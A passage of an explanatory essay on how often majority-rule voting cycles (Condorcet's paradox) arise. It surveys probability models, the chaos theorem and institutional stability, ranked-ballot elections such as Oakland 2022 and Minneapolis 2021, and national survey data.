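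Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, treated the electorate as a random sample from a population with any mixture of rankings, including rankings with ties. For three candidates, they proved that a very large sample has a real chance of a cycle only if the population is exactly tied on all three pairs or its own majority preferences are already intransitive. Among populations whose majority preferences are not intransitive, impartial culture gives the highest probability of a cycle. They conjecture that the same holds for any number of candidates.

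The result from Tsetlin and colleagues also explains why a lower rate of cycles does not show that a model is more realistic. They cite simulations in which letting voters rank candidates as equal cut the rate among a million voters from 8.8% to 5.6%. The researchers who ran these simulations saw this as a step towards realism, but Tsetlin and colleagues reply that practically any change to impartial culture, sensible or not, would have lowered the rate.

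The theorem applies only to very large samples, though. Suppose 50.2% of a population rank A > B > C, 24.9% rank B > C > A, and 24.9% rank C > A > B. The population has no cycle, since 75.1% prefer A to B, 75.1% prefer B to C, and 50.2% prefer A to C. But in a random sample of 1,000 people, C will beat A about 45% of the time, creating a cycle. In a sample of a million, this happens about three times in 100,000.

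If the population itself has a cycle, a larger electorate is more likely to reproduce it. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) points out that some distributions of rankings make a Condorcet winner much rarer than impartial culture does. Another standard model, impartial anonymous culture, allows for such populations. It treats every possible division of the voters among the six rankings as equally likely, so 40% for one ranking and 12% for each of the others is as probable as any other split. With three candidates, the probability of a cycle under this model approaches 1/16, or 6.25%, as the electorate grows, and these cycles can occur without near-ties. That figure might be a reasonable starting point for someone who knew nothing about an electorate, but we usually have some information.

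### A slight common leaning

In 1967 the economists Oliver Williamson and Thomas Sargent modified impartial culture so that each voter holds a common ranking, say A > B > C, with probability θ and otherwise draws a ranking at random. The model later became known as perturbed culture. According to Durand (2026), who uses it to study strategic voting in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, Williamson and Sargent wanted to find out whether Condorcet's paradox matters in practice. If θ is zero, the model is the same as impartial culture. For any θ above zero, the probability that there is no Condorcet winner tends to zero as the electorate grows.

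With 10,000 voters and θ = 0.05, about 500 voters hold the common ranking. The other 9,500 split evenly on average, so the expected majorities of A over B, B over C and A over C are each 500 votes. The standard deviation of each majority is the square root of 10,000, or about 100 votes. A cycle requires chance to reverse at least one of these majorities, and the easiest way is for C to beat A. For that to happen, A's majority over C must fall five standard deviations below its expected value, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million.

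Adding candidates barely raises the probability of a cycle here. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, each with an expected majority of 500, and the probability that chance reverses at least one of them is at most about 1 in 80,000. Under impartial culture, by contrast, an election with ten candidates and this many voters has no Condorcet winner nearly half the time.

This is because the expected majority grows in proportion to the number of voters, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number. In a committee of 100, a θ of 0.05 gives an expected majority of 5 votes against a standard deviation of 10, so cycles are nearly as common as under impartial culture. With a θ of 0.01, it takes 250,000 voters to make cycles as unlikely as they are with a θ of 0.05 and 10,000 voters.

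The argument also applies to polarized electorates, because opposed camps cancel out and only the surplus matters. If 30% of voters rank A > B > C, 25% rank C > B > A and the rest are random, the expected majorities are again 5% of the electorate. The argument would fail if three camps of similar size held the three rankings of Condorcet's original cycle, a case the model excludes by assumption. The model therefore shows that random variation is very unlikely to cause cycles in large electorates, but it cannot rule out that real disagreements take this cyclical form.

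Other models with a favoured ranking behave the same way. In the Mallows model, the probability of a ranking falls with the number of swaps of neighbouring candidates needed to turn it into a reference ranking. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, call the result for large electorates trivial, because the probability that the candidate at the top of the reference ranking is the Condorcet winner tends to 1.

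### Voters and candidates as points in space

Spatial models come closer to how people usually talk about politics. Each issue is a dimension, voters and candidates are points, and a voter prefers whichever candidate is nearer. The economists Florenz Plassmann and Nicolaus Tideman compared 12 models with ranked ballots from real elections, and a spatial model fitted far better than the rest. For three candidates, it gives these rates:

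| Voters | Probability of a cycle |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.06% |

The rate of cycles drops roughly tenfold whenever the electorate grows tenfold. One would expect this if cycles arise only when all three candidates are almost level. Two separate gaps must then be small at once, and the chance of each is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters.

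Plassmann and Tideman (2014), in *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?*, argue that because their simulated elections follow the same distribution as real ones, the frequencies they find should be close to those in real three-candidate elections. That is a better reason to trust a model than its simplicity, but it makes the accuracy of the estimate depend on the quality of the ballot data. Other spatial simulations, with 201 voters and five candidates in two or four dimensions, never produced a cycle rate above 2%, compared with about 25% for five candidates under impartial culture.

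### Why a single line prevents cycles

Gehrlein (1983) notes in *Condorcet's Paradox* that Williamson and Sargent distinguished between calculating the probability of a cycle and finding conditions under which none can occur. Single-peaked preferences are the best-known condition that rules out cycles.

Majority preferences cannot form a cycle when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences. Suppose there were a cycle, and consider only the candidates in it. Order the voters from left to right by the position of their favourite among these candidates, and let M be the middle voter's favourite. Everyone whose favourite is M or a candidate to its left prefers M to any rival on the right, because M is either their favourite or lies between their favourite and that rival. These voters include the middle one, so they are more than half. The same argument works for rivals on the left.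 M therefore beats every other candidate in the cycle, which is impossible because every candidate in a cycle loses to another.

Applied to the full list of candidates, the same argument proves Black's result about the median voter's favourite.

Voters in a real electorate never all agree on how to order the options along one line, but partial agreement is enough to prevent most majority cycles. The political scientist Richard Niemi simulated electorates in which only some voters had single-peaked preferences over three options. Feld and Grofman report in *Partial single-peakedness* that he found in 1969 that a transitive majority ranking became more likely as the share of these voters rose, and that it was almost certain in large groups.

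For example, suppose B is in the middle of the line. Four of the six rankings are then single-peaked, and of those four, three place B above A and three place B above C. Suppose also that only 1,000 of 10,000 voters hold single-peaked preferences, spread evenly over the four rankings, while the other 9,000 rank at random. Among the 1,000, B leads both A and C by 750 to 250. Across all 10,000 voters, B's expected majority over each rival is therefore again 500, with a standard deviation of about 100.

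A cycle can occur even when 99% of voters have single-peaked preferences. If 49.5% of voters rank A > B > C, 49.5% rank B > C > A and 1% rank C > A > B, then A beats B by 50.5 to 49.5, B beats C by 99 to 1, and C beats A by 50.5 to 49.5. A cycle like this needs two very close contests at once.

### Chaos in two dimensions

The median argument assumes that policies can be arranged along a single line, but many decisions have more than one dimension. *The Evolution of Collective Choice Under Majority Rule* summarizes the standard finding that, with two or more dimensions, for any possible policy some majority prefers a different one, unless preferences are strongly symmetric. Preferences are symmetric, roughly, when voters' favourite points balance each other in opposite directions around one central point.

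Imagine a council of three that must decide how much to change spending on schools and roads, in thousands of dollars. Ann wants no change. Ben wants 60 more for schools and nothing more for roads. Carla wants 60 more for roads and nothing more for schools. Each member likes a budget less the further it is, in a straight line, from that member's favourite. The current plan is to add 20 to each, and somebody proposes three amendments in turn:

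| Budget (schools, roads) | Distance from Ann's favourite | From Ben's | From Carla's | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20, +20 | 28.3 | 44.7 | 44.7 | (starting point) |
| +39, +39 | 55.2 | 44.3 | 44.3 | Ben and Carla |
| +39, −38 | 54.5 | 43.4 | 105.5 | Ann and Ben |
| −38, −38 | 53.7 | 105.1 | 105.1 | Ann and Carla |

Every amendment passes by two votes to one. The council ends up with deep cuts that all three members like much less than the plan they started with.

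Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that whenever voters care about distance in this way and every policy loses to some other by majority vote, a chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other, however extreme. Norman Schofield extended the result to a much wider class of preferences in 1978, and it became known as the McKelvey–Schofield chaos theorem. The theorem appears to strongly support Riker, since whoever controls the agenda could obtain any policy.

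The theorem proves that such a chain exists, not that a council will follow it. For that to happen, somebody must know the members' preferences precisely, make the proposals in the right order and face no counter-proposals. The members must also judge each vote in isolation. Carla would be foolish to help pass the last amendment if she could instead propose returning to the first plan, which would win with her vote and Ann's.

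The theorem also assumes that every point in the space is available. An election offers only a handful of candidates, which is why the spatial simulations above produced so few cycles even in four dimensions. Before McKelvey's proof, the economist Gordon Tullock argued that with many voters, cycles would mostly involve proposals near the centre of opinion, with differences so small that few legislators would bother to keep amending them.

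### Rules that stop the wandering

In practice, legislatures do not swing from one extreme policy to another. The political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast attributed this to legislatures' institutions. Committees control which bills reach the floor, amendments must be relevant to the bill, and the rules limit how many amendments members can propose. These rules block most of the moves that the chaos theorem requires. Shepsle and Weingast used the term "structure-induced equilibrium" for a policy that survives because the rules allow no proposal that would defeat it.

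Suppose the council must vote on schools and roads separately. The members' favourite figures for schools are 0, 60 and 0, so the median is 0. The median for roads is also 0. Once both items are at zero, no majority will vote to change either one. Ben and Carla would both prefer to add 20 to each, but they cannot propose the two increases together under this rule.

Riker replied that this only moves the problem from policies to institutions. People also choose institutions, partly for the policies they expect to get. If majorities can cycle over policies, they can cycle over the rules that produce those policies, and members who lose under one rule have a reason to attack it.

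The council shows that the rejoinder has force. Starting from the plan to add 20 to each item, it could use any of three procedures:

| Procedure | Result (schools, roads) | Distance from Ann's favourite | From Ben's | From Carla's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on each item separately | 0, 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Vote on the total, then on how to divide it | +30, +30 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| Ben, as chair, makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer | +28, 0 | 28 | 32 | 66.2 |

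Each procedure gives a stable result. But Ben and Carla prefer the second procedure to the first, Ann and Ben prefer the third to the second, and Ann and Carla prefer the first to the third. The council's preferences over procedures form a cycle, just like its preferences over budgets.

Defenders of the institutional answer can say that rules are harder to change than policies. A constitution may require more than a simple majority for an amendment. A procedure also governs hundreds of later decisions, so the people choosing it often cannot tell whom it will favour, and they have less reason to fight over it than the council does over a single budget. These arguments explain well why legislatures are stable, but they do not answer Riker's deeper point. The result still depends on the rule as well as on the voters, which is what he meant by arbitrary, so a stable policy is not evidence that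 the voters had one collective preference.

Even so, all three procedures give budgets on the edge of the triangle formed by the members' favourites, and none comes close to cutting both items by 38. The political scientist Nicholas Miller offered a general reason to expect results to be limited in this way, and it depends much less on the details of the rules. One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. The uncovered set consists of the options that no other option covers.

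The original plan covers the deep cuts. All three members prefer the plan to the cuts, so any majority that prefers the cuts to some third budget also prefers the plan to it. A politician who campaigned for the cuts could switch to the plan and do at least as well against every opponent, so two candidates competing for office have little reason to adopt covered positions. Legislators who look ahead to later votes also avoid covered outcomes under common amendment procedures.

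If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only option in the uncovered set. If voters' favourite points are spread fairly evenly around a centre, the set is usually small and near that centre. In Condorcet's three-voter cycle, all three candidates are uncovered, so Miller's idea does not help to choose between them. Riker can still argue that the rules or the agenda decide which uncovered option wins. But when the uncovered set is small, they decide only between fairly similar policies, which is a much weaker claim than that majority rule can lead anywhere.

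## Cycles in ranked ballots from real elections

Riker had to guess the second choices of millions of voters in the 1860 election, but ranked ballots record them directly. Scottish councils, parts of Australia, and a growing number of US cities and states use ranked ballots, and many election offices release an anonymous record of every ballot. Researchers can check these records for cycles without selecting elections that look strange. Of nearly 2,000 elections checked, about 99% had a Condorcet winner.

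### From a ballot file to two-way majorities

The raw file records voters' mistakes as well as their preferences. Some voters skip a rank or give two candidates the same rank, and election offices count such ballots differently. Alameda County in California ignores skipped ranks and moves the later names up, while Alaska disregards every name after two skipped ranks in a row. These rules can matter in a very close race. A 2021 council election in Portland, Maine, ended in a tie at 8,529 votes each, and a recount favoured one candidate. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (McCune, 2023) calculates that under the rules used in Minneapolis, the software would have put the other candidate ahead by 13 votes.

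After cleaning the file, researchers count how many voters gave each ranking. For every pair of candidates, they then count how many ballots rank each one above the other. A ranked candidate counts as above any candidate the voter left off, and a ballot that lists neither counts for neither. Finally, they check whether one candidate wins every comparison.

The 2022 election for a school board seat in Oakland, which is in Alameda County, makes a good example because it had only three official candidates: Mike Hutchinson, Pecolia Manigo and Nick Resnick. McCune's figures, without write-in candidates, come to 26,432 ballots. Anyone who listed two of the three had in effect ranked them all, so the ballots reduce to nine types:

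| First choice | Ranked the others | Ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson | Manigo > Resnick | 3,563 |
| Hutchinson | Resnick > Manigo | 2,337 |
| Hutchinson | (neither) | 2,327 |
| Manigo | Hutchinson > Resnick | 4,194 |
| Manigo | Resnick > Hutchinson | 2,150 |
| Manigo | (neither) | 1,846 |
| Resnick | Hutchinson > Manigo | 3,095 |
| Resnick | Manigo > Hutchinson | 3,180 |
| Resnick | (neither) | 3,740 |

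Manigo was ranked first by 8,190 voters and second to Resnick by 3,180, so 11,370 voters preferred her to Hutchinson. By the same count, 8,227 + 3,095 = 11,322 preferred Hutchinson to Manigo. Manigo therefore beats Hutchinson by 48 votes, with the 3,740 voters who listed only Resnick left out of the comparison. Hutchinson beats Resnick by 12,421 to 12,165, and Resnick beats Manigo by 12,352 to 11,753, which completes a majority cycle.

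### Oakland and Minneapolis

Oakland uses IRV, so Manigo, who had 37 fewer first places than Hutchinson, should have been eliminated. Hutchinson would then have beaten Resnick. But the county first declared Resnick the winner because its software left out 235 ballots on which the first rank was blank or held a write-in name. It should have moved the next name up on those ballots. Without them, Hutchinson was 41 votes behind Manigo, so he was eliminated instead, and Resnick beat her. The registrar announced the mistake on 28 December, Resnick resigned, and Hutchinson took the seat in March 2023.

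The mistake changed the result because, in a cycle of three, the winner depends on who is eliminated first. Hutchinson wins if Manigo is eliminated, Resnick wins if Hutchinson is, and Manigo wins if Resnick is. Riker worried that politicians would exploit this deliberately, but in Oakland the order of elimination changed by accident. McCune points out that some of Resnick's supporters could also have elected him by ranking him lower. If 40 voters who ranked Resnick first and Manigo second had swapped the two, Hutchinson would have been eliminated and Resnick would have won.

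The other American case is the 2021 election for the Ward 2 seat on the Minneapolis city council. Two of the five candidates were weak and were eliminated early. *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election* (McCune and McCune, 2021) gives the head-to-head totals for the other three. Yusra Arab, a Democrat, beat the Green incumbent Cam Gordon by 4,324 to 4,098. Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah, a democratic socialist, by 3,708 to 3,635, and Worlobah beat Arab by 4,056 to 4,037. Under IRV, Gordon was eliminated next, and Worlobah won the seat by those 19 votes.

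In both elections, a majority of the voters who expressed a preference between the winner and a particular loser preferred the loser. But each cycle depends on a nearly tied contest. If ten of the voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had preferred Arab, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In Oakland, Hutchinson would have been the Condorcet winner if 25 of the voters who preferred Manigo to Hutchinson had preferred Hutchinson. The models in the previous section predict cycles of this kind in large electorates. Such cycles make the winner arbitrary in roughly the way any near tie does, which is much less than Riker claimed about elections in general.

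### How many elections have a Condorcet winner

The largest counts come from Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, who were testing a new voting rule and needed to know which elections had a Condorcet winner:

| Collection | Contests | With a Condorcet winner | Average candidates | Average ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ranked elections | 538 | 536 (99.6%) | 5 | 70,794 |
| Scottish council contests | 1,070 | 1,056 (98.7%) | 7 | 5,125 |
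| Australian state and local elections | 328 | 328 (100%) | 6 | 48,475 |
| Polls on an online voting site | 22,309 | 16,425 (73.6%) | 9 | 33 |

The averages for the online polls cover only those with a Condorcet winner. The US collection contains 510 elections for public office and 28 for posts in the American Psychological Association. Only two of these elections, in Minneapolis and Oakland, had no Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić find the same cycles there as McCune, with slightly different margins. A Condorcet winner can still lose the election, as happened in Burlington in 2009 and Alaska in August 2022.

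If voters ranked candidates at random, as impartial culture assumes, roughly 135 of the US contests and 395 of the Scottish ones would have no Condorcet winner, instead of the actual 2 and 14. The estimates are rough because they use the average number of candidates, but adjusting for that could not eliminate such a large difference. The ballots are far closer to what the common-leaning and spatial models predict.

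### Ties, small groups and cities

An election can lack a Condorcet winner without containing a cycle. If A and B both beat everyone else but tie with each other, neither has won every contest. Social choice theorists therefore distinguish a strict Condorcet winner, who beats every rival, from a weak one, who may tie with some but loses to none. If there is not even a weak winner, every candidate loses to someone, so there must be a cycle. A chain that moves from each candidate to one who beats them never ends, and because the number of candidates is finite, it must eventually return to an earlier one.

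Two of the 14 Scottish exceptions may well be ties rather than cycles, which would bring the number of Scottish cycles closer to 12. Todd and Volić also applied minimax, a rule that elects the candidate whose worst defeat is the smallest, and it gave a tie in one Glasgow contest and one North Ayrshire contest. That would happen if two candidates tied with each other and beat everyone else.

Ties are a much bigger problem in the online polls. If 32 people choose between two equally popular options, the probability of an exact tie is about 14%, compared with about 1% for 5,000 people. A strict winner among nine options must beat each of the other eight, so some of the 5,884 polls without a strict winner must have had ties and no cycle. Todd and Volić do not report how many, so 26.4% is an upper limit on the share of these polls that had no winner because of a cycle.

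Small groups also have more real cycles, as the spatial models predict. And anyone can use the site to put any list of options to a vote. Voters in a council election can often place the candidates by party or on a left–right scale, but friends choosing a film may have no common scale.

Having few voters doesn't by itself produce a rate like this, however. *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections* (Calia, Conigliari and colleagues, 2023) examined 77 sets of ballots that baseball writers cast for annual awards. Of these, 75 had a Condorcet winner, although one of the awards had 30 voters, about as many as the average online poll. The writers were judging the same performances, and they knew that their ballots would become public, which Calia and colleagues think pushed them towards a consensus. Of a further 69 elections, mostly in trade unions,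 66 had a Condorcet winner.

Boehmer and Schaar (2023) found an even lower rate of Condorcet winners than in the online polls when they analyzed city rankings in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*. The "voters" in these rankings are 12 quality-of-life indicators, each of which ranks 216 cities. Boehmer and Schaar created 500 artificial elections by repeatedly drawing 15 cities and 30 votes at random, and could draw the same indicator more than once per election. A strict Condorcet winner existed in 37% of these elections, and only a weak one in another 28%. In the remaining 35%, every city lost to some other city, so those elections definitely contained a cycle.

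This is useful evidence about what prevents cycles. Indicators measure different things, so a city can easily do well on one and badly on the next. Across all of Boehmer and Schaar's collections, which include sports results and music charts, 86% of the artificial elections had a strict winner, and the rate was about 96% where the rankings largely agreed with one another. The city figure gives anyone who combines unrelated criteria into a league table reason to be cautious, but it is very weak evidence about how often human electorates have cycles.

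### Easy contests

A candidate with more than half of the first places is always the Condorcet winner, so a dataset with many such majorities would make cycles look rarer than they are. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, therefore included only contests in which nobody had a first-round majority. Of their 182 elections, 181 had a Condorcet winner, and the exception was in Minneapolis. Adding the Oakland school board election, which is not in their data, would bring the elections without a Condorcet winner to 2 in 183, or 1.1%. Outright majorities are rare in Scotland, where Wellesley College's *Studying RCV methods with real election data* lists only 13 among 1,128 contests.

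A contest can be one-sided without a first-round majority, though, and many have only two serious candidates. Calia and colleagues mention several uncompetitive races in their data, including Hawaii's 2020 Democratic presidential primary, which Joe Biden won easily after Bernie Sanders had withdrawn. The rate of cycles must be higher than 1% among elections with three evenly matched candidates, but these counts don't show how much higher. That matters for judging whether a three-way race is likely to produce a cycle, but less for Riker's claim, which was about elections in general, including uncompetitive ones.

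### Incomplete ballots

Most voters do not rank everyone. Across 430 single-seat elections, Calia and colleagues found that 41.8% of voters listed only one candidate and 26.4% filled in the whole ballot, with large differences between elections. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, use 35% as the typical share of ballots listing only one candidate in American elections. In 72 of Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 elections, voters could not give a complete ranking because the ballot had too few ranks.

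Short ballots can hide a cycle. Suppose that 100 voters have these preferences:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | A > B > C |
| 35 | B > C > A |
| 25 | C > A > B |

On complete ballots, A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. If everybody lists only a favourite, the two-way results depend only on first choices, and A appears to beat B by 40 to 35 and C by 40 to 25. The ballots then show no cycle, and A looks like the Condorcet winner. But if only 42% of each group list a single name, roughly the share that Calia and colleagues found, the cycle is still visible, with C beating A by about 45 to 40. Incomplete ballots at the usual rate could therefore hide close cycles, but they would often leave a strong one visible.

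Missing rankings can also make ballots show a cycle that voters' full preferences don't contain. McCune raises this possibility for Minneapolis, where voters could rank only three of the five candidates. A voter who ranked both weak candidates had one place left, too few to compare all three strong ones. In Oakland, voters could rank everyone, but 3,740 of them listed only Resnick, and Manigo's margin over Hutchinson was 48 votes. If all of those voters had a preference between Manigo and Hutchinson, and 50.7% of them preferred Hutchinson, he was the real Condorcet winner.

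One way to test this is to assume that voters who listed only one candidate would divide like those with the same favourite who also ranked the others. Under this assumption, the published totals still show both cycles, and the narrowest margin rises from 48 to about 99 votes in Oakland and from 19 to about 175 in Minneapolis. The assumption may be wrong, since people who list one name may follow politics less closely or dislike all the alternatives. If they are indifferent between the others, their ballots leave out no preferences, and the usual count is correct.

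### Several seats, and insincere rankings

The Scottish ballots have a further complication, because 1,049 of the 1,079 contests in Graham-Squire and McCune's database filled more than one seat (*Paradoxical Oddities in Two Multiwinner Elections from Scotland*, 2023). A candidate in a three-seat ward needs just over a quarter of the votes, and votes beyond that number pass to the voters' next choices. Parties often run several candidates in a ward, and their supporters may have little reason to prefer one to another. This can produce near-ties that a single-seat election would not have. Voters might also rank the candidates differently if there were only one seat.

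A Condorcet winner in a Scottish ward is the candidate who would have won if there had been only one seat, with the same candidates and rankings. When there are several seats, the lack of a Condorcet winner may not matter much. In the West Garioch ward of Aberdeenshire in 2022, Moray Grant, Sam Payne and Hazel Smith each beat the other five candidates head-to-head and formed a cycle among themselves. They won all three of the ward's seats.

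Any of these ballots may also be insincere. In the 100-voter example above, IRV eliminates C and elects A. The 35 voters who prefer B can prevent this by ranking C first, which gives C 60 first places. C then has a majority on the ballots, although the voters' real preferences form a cycle. Riker could argue that if voters often do this, a lack of cycles in the ballots proves little about their real preferences.

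Graham-Squire and McCune doubt that voters rank candidates strategically. To do so under IRV, a voter has to predict the order in which candidates will be eliminated, and they found little sign that American voters act on such predictions. They inferred this from the ballots and the difficulty of the task, since they had no separate record of voters' true preferences. Still, strategic voting could hide cycles in a large share of these elections only if it were common and repeatedly turned cycles into clear wins.

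Most of the American contests were for city offices, and all the Scottish ones were for local councils. A cycle is more likely to arise by chance in a ward with a few thousand voters than in a whole country, but a national electorate may divide over more issues, and few countries elect their leaders with ranked ballots.

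## Cycles in surveys of national electorates

In most national elections, a ballot records one choice, not how the voter ranks the other parties. Surveys can supply the missing rankings if respondents rate every party. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, used such ratings to look for cycles in 253 elections in 59 countries. They found only one election in which a cycle left no Condorcet winner, and that cycle disappeared when they corrected the sample.

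### From ratings to rankings

The ratings come from the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems (CSES), an international project whose national teams ask a representative sample the same questions after an election. Respondents say how much they like each of up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella used data from 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections held between 1996 and 2021, with 424,413 respondents in total, or about 1,700 per election.

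A respondent who rates party A at 8 and parties B and C at 5 counts as preferring A to the other two and as indifferent between B and C. For each pair of parties, Barbaro and Kurella counted how many respondents rated each one higher than the other, leaving out those who rated the two equally. They assumed that a respondent who rated only one of the two preferred that one. They then looked for a party that won every comparison, as researchers do with ranked ballots.

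Survey respondents cannot change the result of an election by exaggerating their ratings, so there is less reason than with ballots to worry that insincere answers hide cycles. But an 11-point scale produces many ties, and liking a party is not quite the same as wanting it to govern. Barbaro and Kurella cite a German survey in which people both rated and ranked the parties, and the two orders correlated very highly.

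### One cycle in 253 elections

Only Peru's 2011 presidential election lacked a Condorcet winner because of a cycle. Barbaro and Kurella used bootstrapping to test how much such results depended on who happened to be in the sample. For each election, they drew 10,000 random samples of the same size as the original, with replacement, so some people appeared several times in a sample and others not at all. Only 26% of the Peruvian resamples contained a cycle.

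The Peruvian sample may also have included too few of some candidates' supporters. For some elections, the CSES provides weights based on respondents' political behaviour, which make members of under-represented groups count for more. With these weights, none of the 10,000 resamples contained a cycle, and Alejandro Toledo, a former president, was the Condorcet winner in 96.7% of them. So the cycle probably came from the make-up of the sample. But in Croatia's 2007 election, weighting raised the share of resamples with a cycle from about 1% to 11%.

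Cycles hardly ever appeared in the other resamples. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections and 34 of the 41 presidential ones, there were no cycles in 10,000 resamples. Peru's 2011 parliamentary election had cycles in 18% of resamples, but these also vanished with weighting. Iceland's 2003 election had them in 11%. Barbaro and Kurella's *Electronic supplementary material to ’On the Prevalence of Condorcet’s Paradox’* (2025) lists four more elections with rates between 6% and 8%, somewhat more than the article itself suggests.

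Four other elections had a cycle among parties that all lost to the Condorcet winner. Of the 8,099 possible triples of parties or candidates within the same election, five (0.06%) were cyclic. If respondents had ranked at random, as in impartial culture, about 700 would have been. The 0.06% slightly understates how common cycles are, because many triples include a party that nearly everyone dislikes, which makes a cycle unlikely. About 2% of elections had a cycle somewhere in the order.

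In a survey of 1,700 respondents, the standard error of one party's lead over another is at most about 2.4 percentage points. If an electorate had a cycle in which every majority led by five points or more, over nine in ten random samples of that size would show it. Surveys could easily miss a cycle as close as the one in Oakland, where one of the three contests was decided by 48 votes. Even if all 253 elections were independent, which repeated elections in the same country are not, finding one cycle among them would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

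Lachat and Laslier (2024), in *Alternatives to plurality rule for single-winner elections*, used CSES ratings to simulate different voting rules and, according to Barbaro and Kurella, also found almost no cycles among parties. Because the ratings come from the same project, this result mainly confirms the calculations.

### A close Dutch election

Close contests among several parties often produce no cycle, because one party can narrowly beat each of the others. The closest three-way contest that Barbaro and Kurella found, in the Dutch parliamentary election of 2017, is an example. The Condorcet winner was D66, a centrist liberal party that received only 12% of the vote. Of the 938 respondents, 342 preferred D66 to the conservative VVD, and 327 preferred the VVD to D66. D66 also led the green party GroenLinks by 309 to 274, and the VVD led GroenLinks by 376 to 368.

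The easiest way to get a cycle is for GroenLinks to overtake the VVD and the VVD to overtake D66, while D66 stays ahead of GroenLinks. This table shows how respondents with each ranking affect those two reversals (an equals sign marks a tie):

| Ranking | Respondents | GroenLinks overtakes VVD | VVD overtakes D66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroenLinks > VVD > D66 | 50 | helps | helps |
| GroenLinks > D66 > VVD | 99 | helps | hinders |
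| D66 = GroenLinks > VVD | 137 | helps | hinders |
| D66 > GroenLinks > VVD | 32 | helps | hinders |
| VVD > D66 > GroenLinks | 127 | hinders | helps |
| VVD > D66 = GroenLinks | 75 | hinders | helps |
| VVD > GroenLinks > D66 | 51 | hinders | helps |
| GroenLinks > VVD = D66 | 50 | helps | no effect |
| VVD = GroenLinks > D66 | 24 | no effect | helps |
| VVD = D66 > GroenLinks | 76 | hinders | no effect |
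| D66 > VVD = GroenLinks | 27 | no effect | hinders |
| D66 > VVD > GroenLinks | 47 | hinders | hinders |

The other 143 respondents did not prefer any of the three parties to another. Only 50 people hold the ranking that helps with both reversals, while 521 hold a ranking that helps with one reversal and hinders the other. If a new sample includes more VVD supporters, the VVD gains on D66, but GroenLinks falls further behind the VVD. Barbaro and Kurella imagine adding 16 people to the sample, just enough to reverse both majorities if all of them held the first ranking in the table. They call the probability that all 16 would hold it practically zero.

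Other combinations of respondents could also produce a cycle, and the published rates look too low. The supplement reports cycles in 0.01% of the Dutch resamples, but a normal approximation based on the counts in the table gives about 2%. Under this approximation, GroenLinks overtakes the VVD in about 38% of resamples and the VVD overtakes D66 in about 27%, but both happen in only 3%. In about a third of those, GroenLinks also overtakes D66, so there is no cycle. If the three contests were independent, the probability of a cycle would be about 13%. The argument is therefore sound, but the risk of a cycle is small rather than negligible.

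### Ideology and popularity

D66 stands between GroenLinks and the VVD on the left–right scale. Among respondents with a single least-liked party of the three, 125 liked D66 least, 250 GroenLinks and 268 the VVD. The preferences are therefore roughly single-peaked, although every possible ranking occurs.

Barbaro and Kurella think most elections are like this because people judge parties largely by ideology. They tested this by predicting 1.76 million ratings from the distance between the respondent and the party on a left–right scale. Distance alone accounted for about 51% of the variation in ratings. The 83% they emphasize also includes differences between respondents and between elections that are unrelated to distance. They also say the effect of distance did not vary significantly between elections, but their estimates suggest it varied quite a lot, with an average slope of −2.32 and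 a standard deviation of 1.65.

Barbaro and Kurella used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding the main patterns behind a set of ratings, to estimate how many dimensions each election needed. Three dimensions were enough in 49% of elections and two in another 34%. Single-peakedness along one left–right line therefore cannot be the whole reason cycles are rare. The small number of parties probably matters too, as it did in the spatial simulations.

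Another possible reason is that some politicians are more popular than others. *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle* (Song 2021) used 1,022 surveys from the Politbarometer, a roughly monthly German poll, from 1977 to 2019. Respondents rated an average of about 11 politicians on a scale from −5 to 5. Of 181,579 triples of politicians, 206 (0.11%) were cyclic, including those that involved a tie. Among 41,512 pairs of politicians with different median ratings, the one with the lower median won only 213 times. A ranking by median rating cannot contain a cycle, so any majority cycle must include one of these exceptions or a pair with equal medians.

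Song's result is also a useful check on the main study, because Song left out respondents who had not rated both politicians in a pair, rather than ranking the unrated one last. However, the same politicians appeared in many of the surveys, so the data contain far fewer independent cases than triples.

### Denmark, Romania and the United States

Barbaro and Kurella name two national elections in which earlier research probably found a cycle. One is Denmark's 1994 election, which Kurrild-Klitgaard studied. Barbaro and Kurella could not check his result because their Danish data start in 1998. But for 1998 and 2001 they found the same Condorcet winners as he did, using different data, which is a reason to take his 1994 result seriously.

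The other is the US presidential election of 2016, where the evidence for a cycle is weaker. Potthoff and Munger (2021), in *Condorcet Loser in 2016*, used ratings from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. They concluded that there may have been no clear-cut Condorcet winner, though the Libertarian Gary Johnson may have been one. Donald Trump was apparently the Condorcet loser, who would have lost head-to-head to Hillary Clinton, Johnson and the Green candidate Jill Stein. The lack of a clear winner could mean either a cycle or a contest that was too close to call.

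A different survey, taken in the last days before the vote, did produce clear winners. In *Comparing Voting Methods*, Igersheim, Durand and colleagues (2022) asked one group of Americans about those four candidates and another group about nine, including Bernie Sanders. When respondents rated how much they honestly wanted each candidate to win, Clinton came first among the four. Sanders was the Condorcet winner among the nine, and 54% of those with a preference between him and Clinton preferred him.

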